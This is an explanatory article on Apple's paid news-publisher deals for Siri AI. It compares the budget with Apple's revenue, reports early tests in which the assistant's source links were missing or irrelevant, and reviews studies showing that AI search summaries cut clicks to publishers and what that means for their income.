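Apple could also count original reporting more heavily, so that one use of a newspaper's investigation earned as much as several uses of a rewritten version. Someone would then have to decide which story was the original, which is often disputed. Without such a rule, publishers in a pool have an incentive to produce many short pages that match common questions. They already do this to attract visitors from search engines, so Siri AI would strengthen the habit.

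### The budget compared with Apple's revenue

Apple shares advertising income with publishers in Apple News, and ProRata does the same for its AI answers. Siri AI's answers carry no advertising, so they produce no such income. Apple includes the assistant with devices that people have already bought. Apple may gain if Siri AI leads someone to buy a newer iPhone or keep using Apple products, but no one can work out how much a particular news answer contributed to the sale of a phone.

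Apple therefore has to choose the size of the pool, and any increase would be its decision. When a company shares advertising revenue, publishers' income rises automatically as the service grows. Apple plans to charge for expanded access to its AI features and could divide that money as it divides News+ subscription fees, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

Apple's revenue was about $416 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. If the reported budget is $100 million a year, that is about 0.024 percent of revenue, or roughly two hours' worth. A budget near the top of the nine-figure range would be less than one day's revenue.

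Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Apple planned to pay Google that amount for the model behind the new Siri. A news budget of $100 million a year would be a tenth of that. MacRumors' *Here's How Much Apple is Paying Google to Power the New Siri* (2025) reported that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 for its search engine's place on Apple devices, which is 200 times the $100 million news budget.

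The sum looks less trivial for the publishers. Split equally among the 21 named partners, $100 million would give each about $4.8 million, near the top of the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI was reportedly offering for training rights in 2024. If the $100 million covered three years, each would get about $1.6 million a year. Actual payments would be very unequal, and any unnamed partners would lower the average.

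These comparisons show that Apple could easily afford to pay more, but not that news is worth more to Apple. That depends partly on how often people ask Siri AI about the news, and Apple has published no figures on this. Apple could also have kept answering from open web pages without paying anyone, which limited how much the publishers could demand.

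## Where Siri AI's links lead, and whether readers follow them

Outsiders can check Apple's claims that the partners' reporting will make answers more timely and accurate, and that answers link to their sources on the publishers' own platforms. By early December 2026, the public evidence on accuracy consisted of a few impressions, and the evidence on links came from three questions a journalist asked on the day of the announcement.

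Apple released source links before the deals, so a good link on 30 November did not prove that the deals were working, and a missing link was a fault in the existing feature.

### Three questions on 30 November

Scire, the deputy editor of Nieman Lab, asked Siri AI for Monday's news, the weekend's news and news around Boston. She thought it "answered reasonably well", but the links were much worse.

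| Question | Main stories in the answer | Where the links led |
|---|---|---|
| News around Boston | Not listed | The homepages of The Boston Globe and of the city's CBS and NBC stations |
| Monday's top news | The end of the hurricane season; Amazon's re:Invent conference; failed talks on a unity government in Israel; a White House statement on Nvidia export controls; reports that Kim Jong Un will visit China | A USA TODAY Co. story on Yahoo News; a roundup from the site DailyAI |
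| The weekend's news | The seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to US data centers; Spain's political shift to the right | A South African site's item about a United Nations conference; a press release about supply chains |

None of the three Boston outlets is on Apple's list of partners. The bigger problem for readers is that a homepage changes all day. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) pointed out that someone who opens the Globe a few hours later may see a different lead story. Even if the original story is still there, the reader has to guess which headline matches the sentence in Siri AI's answer. A homepage is also an odd source for an assistant because it holds mostly headlines, so Siri AI either wrote its Boston answer from headlines or used articles and linked to the wrong pages.

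The answer about Monday's news had two links for five subjects. One article can support several facts, as GeekRadar noted, so two links may be enough. But judging by their addresses, one page was a live blog of Florida news and the other a briefing on the AI industry. Those could plausibly cover the hurricane season and Nvidia, but neither is an obvious source for the talks in Israel or Kim's trip to China. The Yahoo link also fell short of what Apple promised, because it opens USA TODAY Co.'s story on Yahoo's platform.

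The weekend answer was the worst of the three, with no link for any of its top stories. The events were too recent for training data, so Siri AI must have fetched something about them that it did not show. The two pages it linked to had Monday's date in their URLs, although the question was about Saturday and Sunday. This is a guess from very few answers, but the search may have matched the word "news" and the current date, and the software may then have listed some of the results without checking which sentences they supported.

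Irrelevant links may do more harm than missing ones. *The Rise of AI Search*, a February 2026 paper, describes a large experiment in which links and citations significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or invented. The paper concludes that a product's design can increase trust in false information. Few people who see two links under a summary of the weekend's news will suspect that one leads to a supply-chain index.

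### How much three questions can show

The three examples show that Siri AI does not always link to the sources behind an answer, but they are far too few to show how often it fails. Even if it failed in only half of all such answers, three failures in a row would occur one time in eight.

Scire also asked only for roundups, which are hard to source because each sentence concerns a different event. Siri AI might link to exactly the right article for a question about one subject, such as "Is the transit strike over?" Unlike the journalists in the European Broadcasting Union's study of other assistants, she did not publish a check of each claim in the answers, so "reasonably well" is an experienced editor's impression. Without answers to the same questions from a week earlier, nobody can tell whether the deals had changed anything.

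Only one of the seven links led to a partner's work, possibly because some partners' stories were not yet live. Apple's release gave no start dates. However, the Associated Press announced the same day that its news "is now available" through Siri AI, and none of the seven links went to the AP. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the AP's stories may have become available slightly after the announcement, and Siri AI may have used them for some of the sentences that had no link.

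A larger problem with the reply is that Apple promised to link to every page Siri AI uses, whether or not the publisher has a contract. A delay in connecting the partners therefore can't explain why the weekend's top stories had no links, or why the Boston answer linked to homepages.

### Accuracy, other languages and spoken answers

Of the two halves of Apple's first claim, timeliness is easier to check. Siri AI's answers on 30 November mentioned events from that day and the preceding weekend. But Siri AI could already search the open web before the deals, so its answers might have been just as timely then.

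The largest informal test of Siri AI's general accuracy predates the partnerships, so its results don't measure the publishers' contribution. In September the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 prompts and called Siri AI "a life changer". Jason Snell linked to the test in Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) and agreed that Siri AI works, but said it isn't perfect. A researcher could repeat any of Pogue's prompts that concern current events and compare the new answers with the originals.

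On 4 December the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) said it was "still untested" whether Siri AI's answers had become more accurate. It had not tested how often links appear either, and it advised readers to tap the source link before repeating anything Siri AI told them. Crosby and Sims's complaint about Newsmax is a reason to expect some bad answers, but it concerns the quality of one source. To measure the effect on answers, someone would have to ask Siri AI a set of questions on subjects that Newsmax has covered badly.

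No later test of Siri AI's news answers seems to have appeared by 5 December, in English or any of its other five languages. Results in English would not reliably predict results in the others, because almost all the named partners publish mainly in English.

Spoken answers also remain untested. Their sources might appear later in the Siri app, but Apple has not said whether it saves links for answers that Siri AI reads aloud. Even if it does, few people would go back to look, so a spoken answer that uses a publisher's work will almost never bring the publisher a visit.

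### How often people click

Apple has published no figures on how often people tap source links. The best evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many of its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that a custom Gemini model writes them from pages that Google's search system supplies, and that each one comes with citations. Siri AI works in much the same way. The main difference is that Google still shows its ordinary results on the same page, so people who ignore the summary's links can still use many others.

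#### Pew's browsing data

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the best-known study in July 2025. According to Spokes Wiki's *Pew Research — AI Overviews suppress clicks*, about 900 US adults had agreed to share their browsing activity, and 58 percent of them made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. Pew could therefore observe what people did instead of relying on their memory.

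People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on about 1 percent of visits. Fortune (2025) also reported that people who saw a summary were more likely to end their browsing session.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same 8 and 15 percent from panel data. Because the figures match so closely, the paper is probably a fuller analysis of Pew's data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It states that such data cannot show cause and effect. Google tends to show summaries for particular kinds of search, and someone who only wants to know the year a film came out might not have clicked a link even without one.

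Google rejected Pew's findings when they appeared, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The second objection is fair, and it took an experiment to address it.

#### An experiment that hid the summaries

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran that experiment. PPC Land reported that 1,065 desktop Chrome users took part. They installed a browser extension that recorded their activity and could change the page they saw. The researchers randomly showed AI Overviews to some people and hid them from others. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should otherwise have searched for similar things. According to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, the participants were in the United States and the experiment lasted two weeks.

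When Google showed a summary, clicks on unpaid search results fell by 39.8 percent, and zero-click searches, which lead to no website, rose by 34.5 percent. These figures come from the paper's June 2026 version; in an earlier version, they were 38 and 33 percent. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

*The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a post by a company that sells search optimisation tools, gives the averages behind the percentages. The table lists these averages alongside Pew's numbers and an analysis of zero-click rates cited in *The Rise of AI Search*.

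| Measure | Without a summary | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a results page with a click on an ordinary result (Pew) | 15% | 8% |
| Clicks on unpaid results per search (Agarwal and Sen) | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Searches that led to no website (Agarwal and Sen) | 54% | 73% |
| Median zero-click rate (*The Rise of AI Search*) | 60% | 80% |

The relative drop in clicks is similar in the first two rows, at 47 and 40 percent, but the click rates differ widely. In the experiment, about 27 percent of searches with a summary led to some website, whereas Pew's participants clicked an ordinary result on only 8 percent of visits. The two studies observed different people and devices and counted clicks differently. The evidence that summaries reduce clicks is strong, but a publisher that used either study to forecast its own visits could be wrong by a factor of three.

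*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared Wikipedia's traffic across its language versions and found a smaller effect. This may be consistent with the experiment, because an article's total traffic includes readers whose search produced no summary, so the average loss should be smaller than the loss on searches with one.

#### Are the remaining visitors worth more?

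Google also defends AI Overviews by saying they send websites higher-quality clicks. If the people who still click are more interested, a site could lose visits but still keep much of the value of its traffic.

Agarwal and Sen tested this too. Their extension recorded how long people stayed on the sites they reached and how often they left straight away, and they reported in ProMarket that neither measure differed between people who saw summaries and people who didn't. Participants who saw summaries also did not rate their searches as better or easier. The loss of clicks came mainly from searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page.

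This is good evidence against Google's claim, although time on a page doesn't fully measure a visit's value. A newspaper cares more about whether a visitor subscribes, and two weeks of browsing by about a thousand people would produce too few new subscriptions to compare.

#### From Google to Siri AI

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and people use Siri AI mostly on phones. The bigger uncertainty is that Siri AI doesn't show a list of search results below its answer. People who want to know more have only the source links to follow, so more than 1 percent may tap them. But the missing list may also reduce clicks, because people who ignore Google's summary still see other links on the page.

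Google's AI Mode, in which people talk to a chatbot instead of reading a page of results, is closer to Siri AI. Agarwal and Sen suggested it might cut traffic to publishers even further, according to MediaCat. Participants who used it were less satisfied and found it harder to get information, so they may choose it less often than ordinary search. Siri AI has an advantage in attracting users because it is built into the phone.

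### Visits that chatbots send

Chatbots send more readers to news sites than they used to. However, *The Rise of AI Search* reports that recent estimates put this traffic well below what publishers lose when readers find what they need on Google's own pages. There is no public estimate of referral traffic from Siri AI.

Publishers are losing the search traffic they have long relied on. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches ended without a visit to another website in the first four months of 2026. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May, blaming the "decimation of search traffic". Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff. AI can't be responsible for all of that loss, because the period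 begins seven months before ChatGPT was released.

Referral traffic doesn't capture all of an assistant's effect on a publisher. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers with publishers that had not blocked them at that point. It tracked both groups' weekly visits before and after the block, so changes that affected all publishers cancel out. The publishers that blocked crawlers lost visits, both in data from two companies that estimate web traffic and in the browsing records of a panel of people, so the decline was not just a drop in bot visits.

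The loss before May 2024 was mostly in direct visits, where someone types a site's address or opens a bookmark. Visits from search engines hardly changed. The study suggests that chatbots mentioned publishers that blocked crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of going to those sites later. If that is right, being named in an answer has some value even when nobody taps a link. But publishers choose when to block crawlers, and may do so when their business is changing in other ways. The evidence also comes from a period when few people used chatbots for news.

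The wording of Siri AI's answers therefore matters commercially. A listener who hears "The Guardian reports that..." might visit The Guardian's site the next morning, but might not if the answer gives the same fact with only a link that goes unread.

### What a publisher would need to know

A publisher paid by use gives up some visits in exchange for money. Whether it gains depends on how much a visit is worth and how many Siri AI replaces. Pogue thought the assistant replaces "most Google searches", which should worry publishers.

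Suppose people ask Siri AI 100 questions they would otherwise have typed into Google, and each answer uses one story from the same publisher. At the rate in the experiment, Google would have sent 37 clicks to websites, even with its summaries switched on. For simplicity, assume all 37 would have gone to this publisher. If people tap Siri AI's links as rarely as they clicked the sources in Google's summaries, the publisher gets one visit instead of 37. At an invented price of one cent per use, Apple pays the publisher $1 for the 100 answers.

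The publisher breaks even if a visit is worth about 2.8 cents. If each visit brings in 2 cents of advertising, it loses 72 cents to earn $1. If one visit in 2,000 also leads to a $100 subscription, a visit is worth another 5 cents, and the publisher loses $2.52 to earn the same $1. A free site could therefore profit from terms that would lose a subscription newspaper money.

In a usage-based pool, the payment per use could fall to half a cent as total use grew, but each answer would still replace the same number of visits. The free site would then earn 50 cents for every 72 cents it lost.

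These sums overstate the loss because people ask Siri AI some questions they would never have bothered to type into Google, and because many of the lost clicks would have gone to other publishers' sites.

#### The alternative to signing

The calculation also compares a world with Siri AI to one without it, which is not a choice any publisher has. If a newspaper turns Apple down, Siri AI can usually answer from another outlet's report of the same event, in which case the newspaper loses the visits anyway and gets no payment. For widely covered news, the sensible comparison is between signing and having a competitor's story used instead.

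If a newspaper's exclusive story is behind a paywall, people may have to visit the newspaper's site to read it unless the newspaper signs with Apple. Publishers therefore have the most reason to hold back their most distinctive stories from Apple, and those are probably the ones Apple most wants.

#### Which figures would settle it

To tell whether readers follow Siri AI's links, a publisher needs to know how many answers used its stories, how many of those showed a link to its site, and how many people tapped the link. Apple is the only source for several of these numbers. Separate figures for spoken and on-screen answers would also help. GeekRadar noted that Apple's announcement includes no figures for the traffic publishers receive.

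*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) used a single niche website's server logs to examine the pages ChatGPT fetched to answer users' questions, the visits ChatGPT sent, and the visits by crawlers building a search index. A newspaper could study Apple's crawler and visits from Siri AI in the same way, but its logs would miss a lot. Apple keeps stored copies of pages, and a partner's stories may arrive through a direct feed, so Apple could use one recorded fetch for thousands of answers. Visits from links opened in an app also often carry no record of their source, so unless Apple labels them, the publisher may count visits from Siri AI as direct visits.

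Even complete figures from Apple would not show how many visits publishers lost because readers relied on Siri AI's answers. To estimate that number, a publisher could keep a random half of its new stories out of Siri AI for a few months and compare visits to the two halves. This would be technically simple because Apple already lets any website exclude individual pages from generated answers, but the publisher's contract would have to allow it. Siri AI would sometimes answer from a competitor's story in place of an excluded one, as it would if the publisher had not signed.
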